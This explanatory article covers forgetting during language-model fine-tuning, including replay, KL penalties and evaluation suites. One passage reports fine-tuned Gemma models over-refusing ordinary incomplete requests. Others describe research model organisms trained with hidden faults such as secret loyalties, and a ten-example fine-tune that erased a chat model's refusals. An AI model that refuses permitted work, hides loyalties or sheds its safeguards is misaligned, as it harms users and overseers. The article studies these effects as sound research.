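# Preserving a language model's earlier behaviour during further fine-tuning

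## How fine-tuning changes earlier behaviour

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers fine-tune language models to teach them a new subject, output format or manner of answering, but the training usually changes other behaviour too. A model may lose accuracy on subjects absent from the new examples, follow instructions less reliably, or comply with requests it used to refuse. Researchers call this forgetting, meaning that further training has weakened an ability or behaviour it did not target. Severe forgetting has been called "catastrophic forgetting" or "catastrophic interference" since the late 1980s.

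### From next-token prediction to a chat model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these steps, as the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to Nathan Lambert's online textbook on training from human feedback, sets out:

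$$p_\theta(w_1 w_2\cdots w_n)=p_\theta(w_1)\;p_\theta(w_2\mid w_1)\cdots p_\theta(w_n\mid w_1\cdots w_{n-1})$$

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens in order, and θ is the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it and repeats. A model's factual knowledge, tone and refusals are patterns in these probabilities.

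Pretraining fits the weights to a very large body of text by making each actual next token a little more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning then trains this model on requests paired with good answers. In an example from Hugging Face's *a smol course documentation*, a base model completes a sentence about the weather, while an instruction-tuned model answers a question about it. Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given answers to given prompts. For a prompt x and answer y, the SFT loss is −log P(y | x), computed as a sum over the answer's tokens. This is a hard-target loss because it counts only the token in the text as correct, even when other tokens would be sensible. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model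 grades them, and the update makes highly graded answers more probable.

A model receives a conversation as a single token sequence. The chat template is the fixed format that uses special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Many models also have a beginning-of-sequence token, which goes at the start of a text. In an example in the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a base model's prompt is this token followed by the words to continue. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that a template should already contain the special tokens it needs, and that adding them again can hurt performance. Anyone sampling or testing a chat model's earlier behaviour therefore has to reproduce its format exactly.

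### Why training on one thing damages another

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on several thousand exercises in Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. The model improves at Verilog but starts to get more general-knowledge questions wrong, although nothing in the Verilog data contradicts any fact of history or geography. This happens because both skills depend on the same weights, while the loss measures only performance on Verilog. A change to the weights that makes a circuit description slightly more probable lowers the loss, even if it also makes the name of a capital city much less probable.

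*VeriInteresting* (2026), a study of prompts for Verilog generation, found that a Verilog-tuned reasoning model did very well on its specialised task but got worse when the prompts changed modestly. The study attributes this to training examples that enforced one rigid input and output format, which weakened the model's broader instruction following.

A line of calculus makes the cause exact. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes a small step of size η (the learning rate) the opposite way. If that step follows the gradient of the new loss alone, the old loss changes by approximately

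$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}^{\top}\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

When the gradients of the old and new losses point in broadly the same direction, training on the new task also improves the old skill. When they are perpendicular, the old skill does not change, and when they oppose each other, the old loss rises. Ordinary SFT computes only the gradient of the new loss, so it has no mechanism for avoiding updates that raise the old loss.

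In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this account on question-answering benchmarks by training models on the questions they had answered incorrectly. On medical questions, their smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned 191 new answers and lost 264 old ones. They then ranked the previously correct questions whose gradients opposed the new training by the strength of that opposition. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 36% of the most strongly opposed third wrong after training, against 0.9% of the least opposed third. The pattern held across most models and benchmarks, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed almost no difference on medical questions (12.6% against 11.1%). This is not surprising, because the formula describes one small training step and a training run takes many.

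Forgetting in this sense need not mean that the information has gone. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, split the loss on an old task into two parts. For a correct answer y within a set S of old answers,

$$-\log p(y\mid x)=-\log p(y\mid x,\,Y\in S)\;-\;\log p(S\mid x)$$

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at telling the old answers apart, called confusion here, and can move probability from the old answers to other tokens, called leakage. In one experiment, three small models learned to label the sentiment of sentences and then to label news topics. Leakage rose in all 18 runs, while confusion fell in 16 of them. In one group of runs, the model never produced the correct sentiment label as its top choice, yet it still ranked the right label above the wrong one for 63% to 81% of the test texts. Choosing between two one-token labels is much simpler than open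 conversation, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat a score of zero as proof of erasure.

The same experiments complicate the one-step formula. Most language-model training uses Adam or a similar optimiser, which combines the current gradient with a decaying average of earlier ones. Ruscio and colleagues replayed 13 runs update by update and found that in each, over the whole run, the earlier gradients pushed probability away from the old answers and the current gradient pushed it back. Some of the damage therefore comes from the optimiser still applying gradients it computed at an earlier state of the model.

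It is less clear where in the network the damage occurs. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different groups of weights in turn and traced forgetting mainly to the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in the new text. An output embedding is the list of numbers that converts the model's internal state into a score for one token. Yang and colleagues found that typically half to three quarters of all parameters had opposed gradients. Both findings can be true, because a count of parameters that move the wrong way does not measure how much harm each one does, and the two teams trained on different kinds of data.

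### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Any talk of changed behaviour needs a standard of comparison. The usual one is a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before the new training. For the same preceding text, the reference model and the trained model each give a distribution over the next token, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

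$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because only P weights the sum. With the reference model as P and the trained model as Q, it is called forward KL, and it grows when the trained model lowers the probability of tokens that were likely under the reference model. Swapping the two gives reverse KL, which grows when the trained model assigns probability to tokens that were very unlikely under the reference model.

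A KL penalty is a loss term, based on either forward or reverse KL, that grows as the trained model's predictions move away from the reference model's. If the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and fine-tuning shifts these to 0.99 and 0.01, forward KL is about 1.61 and reverse KL about 0.64 (using natural logarithms). If the second answer's probability falls to zero, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL rises only to about 0.69.

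The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss has no term that keeps the model close to the reference model. Lambert's *Regularization* shows that this loss equals, up to a constant, the forward KL divergence between the distribution of the training answers and the model, so minimising it pulls the model towards the data. The standard reinforcement-learning objective for language models does penalise distance from the reference model, by subtracting a weighted reverse KL divergence from the reward, but the penalty applies only on the prompts in the reinforcement-learning set.

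Training data can also be divided into on-policy and off-policy data. On-policy data is text sampled from the model as it currently is. Off-policy data is all other text, including text written by people, text produced by a stronger model, and text the reference model generated before training began, if the weights have since changed. Lambert's intuition for why this might matter is that a model already assigns fairly high probability to its own samples, so each update starts close to its present behaviour, whereas a fixed set of outside answers can be arbitrarily far from it.

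### Early work on the problem

The problem is much older than language models. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen that made it famous in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that add two. Within one to five passes over the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network got none right, whereas people forget gradually. An early remedy was rehearsal, which mixes old items in with the new ones. For cases where the old items are no longer available, Anthony Robins proposed in 1995 to feed the network random inputs, record its outputs, and rehearse on those pairs. By French's account, this pseudo-rehearsal greatly reduced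 forgetting, though it worked less well than rehearsing the originals. Random inputs can also produce false labels that interfere with new learning. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Learning* (Aleixo, Colonna and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cat and dog classifier that is later trained to recognise birds. If a random image looks like a bird, the old network labels it a cat or a dog, and rehearsing that label makes it harder to learn about birds.

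Two methods from the deep-learning period set the pattern for much later work. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, worked with image classifiers whose original training pictures were unavailable. They ran the old network on the new task's images and recorded its probabilities for the old categories. They then trained the network to fit the new labels while keeping its outputs for the old categories close to the recorded ones. They acknowledged that new images may represent the old task poorly. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation, which pulls each weight toward its old value, most strongly for the weights that matter most to the old task. They were optimistic because many different settings of a large network's weights perform equally well, so a good solution to the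 new task probably exists near the old one. Aleixo and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that finding a setting that suits every task is NP-hard in general, but this result concerns worst cases, and approximate methods can still be useful.

### What a method can hold fixed

These early methods already differ in what they try to keep in place. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, make the sorting explicit by adding three terms to the SFT loss:

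$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{SFT}}+R_{\text{data}}+R_{\text{function}}+R_{\text{weight}}$$

The data term covers replay, the modern name for rehearsal, which adds examples of earlier behaviour to the new training mix so that the old skill also contributes to the gradient. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, an early model trained from human feedback, by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to recover performance lost on public benchmarks. Most people who fine-tune a model cannot do the same because, as *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out, the original pretraining data is rarely available. Self-generated replay, which developed from Robins's idea, uses text generated by the reference model instead. The text can come from unprompted sampling, in which the model writes from a start token or an empty template, or from prompted sampling,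 in which it answers actual requests.

The function term acts on the model's predictions, as in Learning without Forgetting or a KL penalty towards the reference model. These methods can overlap with replay. For example, Zhang and colleagues generate replay text from the earlier model and also train on that model's full next-token probabilities for the text, which preserves both data and predictions.

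Weight methods leave text and predictions aside and limit how far the parameters can move. Elastic weight consolidation does so with a penalty. A blunter approach is to freeze most of the network. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a very common way to fine-tune, freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small addition to it:

$$W=W_0+\rho BA$$

Here ρ is a scaling constant, and A and B are matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. The model's behaviour can still change while W₀ is frozen, because the model computes with the sum. Yang and colleagues observed similar forgetting when they trained with LoRA.

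Another option is to change the new task's answers instead of adding a protective term. Many different wordings can teach the same content, and some are far more probable under the existing model than others. A developer can have the model reword the answers before training, or train it on answers it generates during training. One possible reason this could help is that, with a hard-target loss, the push on the target token's score equals one minus the probability the model already gives that token, so a token at 0.1 gets nine times the push of a token at 0.9.

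## Measuring what a model has lost

To judge how well a method limits forgetting, a developer needs a record of the model before fine-tuning. This record should include the model itself and the exact chat template, system prompt and sampling settings used in the tests. It should also include the model's full answer to every test question, because some losses show up only when someone compares individual answers or reads the text. In *CapTrack*, a study of forgetting in models with up to 80 billion parameters, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) ran every test three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. On a test of only 97 questions, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between two models may be due to chance.

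### Gain and drop

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, describe each training run with two numbers. Write θ₀ for the reference model, θ for the trained model, A_new for accuracy on the target task, and A₁ to Aₙ for accuracy on n tests of other abilities. The target gain G and the non-target drop D are then

$$G=A_{\text{new}}(\theta)-A_{\text{new}}(\theta_0),\qquad D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[A_i(\theta_0)-A_i(\theta)\big]$$

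A developer can score each run by its gain minus its drop (G − D), or set a maximum drop, say two points, and choose the run with the largest gain among those within that limit.

Suppose the company from the previous section does three training runs with different settings when it fine-tunes its chat model on Verilog. The scores below are invented and given in per cent.

| Test | Before | Run A | Run B | Run C |
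|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verilog (target) | 42 | 71 | 69 | 47 |
| General knowledge | 70 | 69 | 70 | 70 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
| Instruction following | 80 | 62 | 78 | 80 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 96 | 84 | 95 | 96 |
| **Gain G** | | 29 | 27 | 5 |
| **Drop D** | | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| **G − D** | | 20 | 26 | 5 |

A company that measured only Verilog would ship run A, gaining two points on Verilog but losing eight on other abilities. Real runs can be just as lopsided. When Joshi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, one choice of settings scored 1.03 points lower on the target task than the settings that did best on it, but kept 9.27 points more on other abilities.

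G − D gives a point on Verilog the same weight as a point on the average of the other tests, which is odd when one of those tests measures refusals. Limiting the loss on each important test separately is safer than limiting only the average loss.

### What an average hides

Run A's average drop of 9 includes a drop of 18 in instruction following. If the company added ten more knowledge quizzes that each fell by one point, the average drop would shrink to about 3.3, but the model would be no better. An average can obscure a large loss in practice too. In tests by Thede and colleagues, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, while its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

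Thede and colleagues call a fall of 1% to 5% of the original score minor, 5% to 10% moderate, 10% to 20% major, and anything larger catastrophic. Run A's instruction-following score fell from 80 to 62, a drop of 22.5%, which would count as catastrophic.

Even the score on a single test is an average. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore measure the share of questions that go from right to wrong (F) separately from the share that go from wrong to right (backward transfer, BT). The change in accuracy is BT − F. If accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 70% to 69%, the model may have lost 10 correct answers and gained none, or it may have lost 110 and gained 100.

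Some of these flips are luck. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. Every k − 1 wrong guesses then come with one right guess on average, so a model with accuracy a has a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of lucky answers. Harmon and colleagues multiply the lucky share before training by the error rate afterwards to estimate the flips due to chance:

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

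With four options and the accuracies above, this is 0.10 × 0.31, or about 3% of the questions, so about 8 of the 11 percentage points are real losses. The correction is probably too small, because a model tends to guess at the same questions before and after training. If it guessed at exactly the same 40% both times, luck alone would turn 7.5% of all answers from right to wrong. Running the reference model twice with different seeds and counting the flips between the two runs gives a more direct baseline.

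Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to nearly 30 combinations of model and training. Instruction tuning mostly caused low to moderate forgetting. Forgetting was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved substantially. In an overall average, these gains and losses would have offset each other.

### What belongs in the test set

Thede and colleagues group tests by whether they measure what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, or how reliably it carries out instructions. Their suite draws about 19,300 examples from 28 existing benchmarks. A smaller suite should still cover the following.

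| Area | What to measure | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts outside the new subject, in several languages | MMLU-Pro, PopQA |
| Reasoning | Mathematics and other problems with several steps | GSM8K, MATH |
| Instruction following | Constraints that a program can check | IFEval |
| Refusals | Harmful requests, both plain and disguised | HarmBench, WildJailbreak |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | XSTest |
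| Coherence | Consistency over several turns, well-formed reasoning | MT-Bench, second turn |
| Tone | Length, hedging and formatting of ordinary answers | MT-Bench, first turn |
| Leakage | Names and phrases from the training text in answers to unrelated prompts | Usually home-made |

Some of the largest changes occur in the lower half of the table, which is easy to leave out. After supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, Gemma models scored 54.9% lower on complying with requests that lacked some information, because they refused more often. Their answers also became 39.3% less verbose. Whether shorter answers are a loss depends on the product, but the developer should know about the change.

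The tests should also require the model to generate text, because multiple-choice tests alone can miss most of the loss. In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, most of the drop came from tests of generated text, such as code, mathematics and refusals, while scores on tests with fixed answer options stayed comparatively stable.

Public benchmarks do not test every behaviour a product relies on, so developers have to write their own tests for the rest. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, describes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that acknowledged non-food queries 99.6% of the time before training on nutrition data and 10.7% of the time afterwards.

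Running every test on every training run is expensive. Joshi and colleagues found that three tests (MMLU, MATH and a test of refusals) picked the same settings as their full set of nine categories on all three target tasks. The choice of tests matters, since only 23 of the 84 possible trios matched the full set's choice on the first task. Three tests are enough to rank candidates, but developers should still run the whole suite on the model they intend to release.

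### Damage in published models

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* applied a suite of this kind to models that other researchers had released. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a fault, such as a secret loyalty, so that they can study it or practise detecting it. The tested models came from three collections: Open Character Training, which gives models personalities such as poetic or loving; AuditBench, which gives them hidden faults; and a set of models with emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

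Most of the models did well on MMLU, but none came close to its original model across the full suite. They were worse at following instructions and predicting ordinary web text. Almost all became less consistent when choosing between pairs of outcomes, which the team used to measure how coherent their preferences were.

Reading the answers revealed damage that the benchmarks had missed. One AuditBench model, built on a Qwen model that normally reasons between special markers before answering, produced correct reasoning blocks 56% of the time, down from 100%. In other cases it filled the block with junk or left out the markers. Several AuditBench models also repeated their training text, which described a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. When the team asked one model what had inspired the author to write "this book", it answered PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions from these Qwen models, 15.2%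 mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. The team examined 300 of the completions that did and judged 41% to be complete non sequiturs.

Commenters on the post disputed how much of this is damage. An AuditBench developer replied that the team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a new template that lacked the reasoning markers, which probably explains the broken blocks. Another commenter argued that worse prediction of web text is weak evidence of damage to a chat model, and that nobody should expect a model trained to be poetic to follow precise instructions. These reasonable objections weaken the case that the models are broadly damaged. The leakage is harder to dismiss, and a third commenter reported finding it in many public model organisms outside AuditBench.

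That commenter also described a way to search for leakage without knowing what to look for. The fine-tuned model writes many completions from varied openings, and a program ranks them by how much more probable they are under that model than under a trusted reference model. In many of the models, text that revealed the new training appeared among the top 10 or 100 completions.

### Erased or only out of reach

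A model that answers wrongly after training may still have the ability, even though the prompt no longer brings it out, as the sentiment-label experiment in the previous section showed. Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan argued in 2023 that much forgetting is of this kind. As Harmon and colleagues summarise it, the argument is that fine-tuning skews the model's inference about which task it is facing but leaves the ability in place. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work as evidence that a different prompt can restore a lost capability.

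Changing the prompt is still the easiest way to check whether a model has lost an ability or just isn't showing it. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on code would answer a plain factual question and then continue with program code, which made the answer hard to extract and score. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem. The AuditBench model with the broken reasoning blocks could still use a block effectively when the testers forced it to open one.

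In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues used retraining instead. They instruction-tuned two Llama 2 models for ten passes over the data, then briefly trained copies from different stages on ordinary web text. They chose text that the original model already predicted well, so that it would teach little new. Copies from early in the tuning regained or exceeded their original knowledge scores, and the study calls this recoverable loss pseudo forgetting. The scores no longer fully recovered after about four passes for the 7-billion-parameter model and two for the 13-billion-parameter one.

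Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, made the test stricter by using invented biographies, so that they knew exactly which facts the model had been trained on. When they trained it on new people, its accuracy on questions about the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained it on questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. Even when they started from the model at the end of the new training, accuracy was about 96%. The retraining data contained none of the tested answers, so the model must have kept them.

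The same study trained a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity. Its safety score fell from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence because the score measures only whether the model resists harmful requests. A model that refused everything would score equally well, which is one reason to also test for over-refusal.

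Two studies from 2026 tracked the loss during training. Palit and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on facts about invented people. Recall of older facts collapsed early, recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly eroded. By their account, the new answers at first push the internal states of all the old facts in a common direction, which makes the facts inaccessible but leaves them intact. To test this, they removed the largest direction from the change in each weight matrix, and most of the collapse disappeared. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When the new facts concerned real products, recall never recovered on its own, but the same edit restored most of it.

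In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal states distinguished coherent French from shuffled French for longer. Until that distinction was lost, the model could relearn French immediately, but afterwards it relearned much less readily. Larger Qwen models trained to write code showed a similar delay only in some cases.

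The studies agree that abilities lost early in fine-tuning are mostly hidden rather than erased, and that longer training destroys some of what the model had learned. Most of the evidence comes from small models, and from facts or languages, which are easier to track than judgement or tone. Quick recovery after brief retraining is weaker evidence that an ability was only hidden when the ability is a skill rather than a fact, because the retraining may have taught the skill again. Giving the same retraining to a comparable model that never had the skill would help to show whether this happened. Users get the wrong answer whether an ability is hidden or destroyed, but a hidden one is much easier to restore. This is also true of harmful abilities that safety training has only hidden.

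### Comparing methods at the same gain

Run C in the Verilog table forgot nothing because it learned very little. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) points out that leaving a model unchanged minimises forgetting. A small drop in earlier performance therefore counts in a method's favour only when considered alongside the gain on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports both, and *RL's Razor* (2025) compares methods at similar performance on the new task. *RL's Razor* also found that KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting.

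The choice of learning rates can change which method appears to forget less. A 2024 study by Dan Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learns less and forgets less than training all the weights. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, reproduced that result when each method used only the learning rate at which it learned most. They then compared the methods across a range of learning rates, including checkpoints saved partway through training. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less at a lower learning rate, so the difference in the original comparison was partly an effect of the learning rates used.

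To compare methods fairly, a developer should run each one at several settings, save checkpoints along the way, and plot the drop in earlier performance against the gain on the new task. The developer can then compare the methods at a gain they all reach. If their ranges of gain do not overlap, the experiment cannot rank them. Each method should also get a similar number of attempts, since the best of forty runs tends to beat the best of twenty by luck. The developer should choose the settings on one set of questions and report the results on another.

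## Replaying old training data or text sampled without a prompt

With replay, the old data counts towards the loss again. If it supplies a share p of the training examples and the new task supplies the rest, the average loss is

$$L_{\text{mix}}=(1-p)\,L_{\text{new}}+p\,L_{\text{old}}$$

One small training step of size η then changes the old loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}^{\top}\nabla L_{\text{new}}-\eta\,p\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{old}}\rVert^{2}$$

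The first term is the change that ordinary SFT causes, scaled by 1 − p. The second term always lowers the old loss. It is close to zero at the start of fine-tuning, because the model still fits its old data about as well as it can, and it grows as the model drifts away. A small share of old data may therefore have almost no effect in the first steps but still stop the damage from building up.

### How much old data is enough

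Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the effect in 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text in turn, including Wikipedia articles, program code, emails and mathematics exercises. The fine-tuning sets held between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and pretraining text made up between 0% and 5% of the mixture. For each run, the team took the checkpoint that best predicted held-out text from the new domain and measured its loss on pretraining text. The results fit this formula:

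$$L_{\text{old}}^{\text{after}}=L_{\text{old}}^{\text{before}}+A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}}+E$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and p the share of pretraining text. The team fitted the constants A, B, E, α and β separately for each domain. Forgetting decreases with N and increases with D, because a larger fine-tuning set allows more training before the loss on the new domain stops improving. In the formula, replay has the same effect as multiplying N by 1 + Bp, so a larger B means that the same share of pretraining text reduces forgetting more.

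The table shows the formula's predictions for the smallest model after training on 30 million tokens. The rises in pretraining loss are approximate because they are calculated from the published constants, which are rounded.

| New text | B | Rise with no replay | Rise with 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 287 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 544 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Program code (GitHub) | 1,512 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
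| Mathematics exercises | 9,135 | 1.82 | 0.12 |

Bethune and colleagues offer 1% replay as a rule of thumb for preventing forgetting. This fits the mathematics exercises, where 1% removes over nine tenths of the rise. On Wikipedia it removes only about a third, but the rise was much smaller to begin with because Wikipedia resembles the web text the model had already been trained on. The constant E, about 0.05 in every domain, remains regardless of the share of replay. The team attributes it to the learning rate, which they held constant during fine-tuning at a higher value than at the end of pretraining.

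The formula's average error is 0.49% of the loss, or about 0.015 if the loss is 3. That is negligible compared with a rise of 1.82 but not with one of 0.06. The formula also extrapolates fairly well. With constants fitted only to models of up to 334 million parameters and sets of up to 3 million tokens, it predicted the pretraining loss of the two larger models, on larger sets, with an average error of 0.83%.

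One per cent of old data amounts to very little text. In one run, the best checkpoint came after about 1,800 steps, when the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of old data. The variety of the old text matters more than the amount. Long runs that repeated a restricted supply of old text overfitted the repeated passages, and the loss on other pretraining text went up. A developer who has plenty of old data should keep drawing fresh examples from it.

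Replay at these shares barely hurt performance on the new task, and a little old text even helped slightly when fine-tuning data was scarce. However, these results cover only base models' loss on web text, so replaying 1% of web text may not preserve a chat model's refusals or its tendency to follow instructions.

### When replay helps the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, tested whether replay improves performance on the new task itself. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models on general web text and fine-tuned them on just 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction-following examples. They held the total number of training steps fixed, so each step of replay during fine-tuning meant one fewer step of pretraining.

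Replay made fine-tuning more data-efficient. To match the loss reached on the new task with the best share of replay, ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.87 times as much new data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. Replay also reduced forgetting of the web text. The gain was largest when the new material was rare in pretraining. In a variant where the model saw three quarters of the new data during pretraining, replay no longer helped.

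Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replaying old data would improve performance on the target task. First, the loss jumps in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and replay makes the change of data less abrupt and gives the model more steps to recover. Second, a model can overfit a small dataset, and old data counteracts this. In a simple regression problem they use to illustrate the second reason, adding old data points reduced overfitting to noise in the new ones. Neither explanation is settled. An ordinary penalty on large weights worked better than replay in the regression problem, but the equivalent penalty did little for the language models.

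The effect also appeared in larger models. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model to navigate websites. Without replay, its accuracy was 32.86%. Mixing in general instruction-following conversations improved accuracy by up to 4.5%, more than mixing in examples from a different web-navigation dataset did. When they trained a base model of the same size on Basque, replaying web text improved its accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%.

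These gains came from replay shares much larger than 1%, and the small-model experiments tried shares from 25% to 87.5%. To keep the same amount of training on new data, a run with replay share ρ needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, so a share of 25% adds a third to the number of steps and a share of 75% quadruples it. This is usually practical because fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining, but a developer who only wants to limit forgetting should try a small share first.

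### Substitutes and mixtures

Meta has not released the data behind its Llama models, so Kotha and Liang had to use similar public datasets for their larger tests. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that substitute data alone cut forgetting in LoRA fine-tuning to about a third, with no loss of learning on the new task. Adding a light penalty on change cut it to less than a seventh. Without replay, forgetting seemed to get worse here as the models grew, whereas Bethune and colleagues found that larger models forget less. The two studies trained different sets of weights on different kinds of data, so a developer can't rely on size alone to limit forgetting.

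Substitute data comes from a different distribution than the data it replaces, so a hard-target loss teaches the model the substitute's distribution, which may not match the model's earlier behaviour. This risk depends heavily on the choice of loss, which the section on losses covers.

Some developers have the original data and can also generate more. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* by Drayson (2026) describes such a case. Drayson's company, Locai Labs, started from Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model whose maker, NVIDIA, has published its training data. The company wanted to add Welsh, knowledge of British culture and skill at working in a computer terminal. Its training mixture included three kinds of replay:

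- 15,000 examples from Nemotron's own instruction-following data;
- 8,200 answers that the unmodified Nemotron gave to requests from a public chat dataset, some with its reasoning mode on and some with it off;
- about 2,100 longer examples of the unmodified model's reasoning.

Together these made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal sessions were long. A replay share can refer to examples or tokens, so it helps to check which one a published recipe uses.

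The finished model scored 94.01% on the mathematics test GSM8K, up from 93.56% before fine-tuning. It matched or beat the original on instruction following and completed fewer harmful tasks. How much replay contributed is unclear, because Drayson reports no 120-billion-parameter run without it, and training a small LoRA addition for a single pass would have limited the changes anyway.

In trials on a 4-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning without generated replay lowered the instruction-following score from 88.7% to 86.1%, and adding generated replay brought it back to 88.2%. The mathematics score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and was 81.1% with it. The replay consisted of chat and instruction-following answers, so it may have contained too little mathematics to help. Drayson changed other settings between these runs and warns against reading them as a controlled comparison. The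 incomplete recovery was one reason for adding original Nemotron data to the final mixture.

### Sampling from the model without a prompt

If the original data is unavailable and no good substitute exists, the model can write its own replay text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, describe a simple way to do this:

1. Save the reference model before fine-tuning.
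2. Give the reference model only the token that marks the start of a text, with no chat template, system prompt or request.
3. Draw each token at random from the model's own probabilities, without sharpening or flattening them (a temperature of 1), until the text reaches a fixed length.
4. Repeat the process to build up a collection of independent texts.
5. During fine-tuning, train on these texts alongside the new examples.

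For the last step, Marek and colleagues usually drew two batches for every update, one of new examples and one of replay, and added the two losses:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

The coefficient λ sets the weight given to replay. By default, replay batches were a quarter the size of the new-task batches, to save computation. Some runs instead mixed replay and new-task text in one batch and computed a single loss, which is easier to add to existing training code.

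This works because minimising the pretraining loss pulls the model's distribution towards that of the training text. Like the SFT loss, the pretraining loss equals a forward KL divergence plus a constant. A well-trained model's distribution therefore approximates the training distribution, and sampling one token at a time at temperature 1 draws exactly from that approximation. If recipes made up 2% of the training text, they should make up roughly 2% of the samples.

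The samples also reproduce whatever the model learned badly. Material that is rare in the training data is rare in the samples, so a small collection may miss it. Kotha and Liang note that Basque makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If a model wrote Basque documents at that rate, 2,000 samples would have about an even chance of containing none, and 10,000 would contain three or four on average. To protect a rare skill, it is safer to sample examples of it deliberately than to rely on chance.

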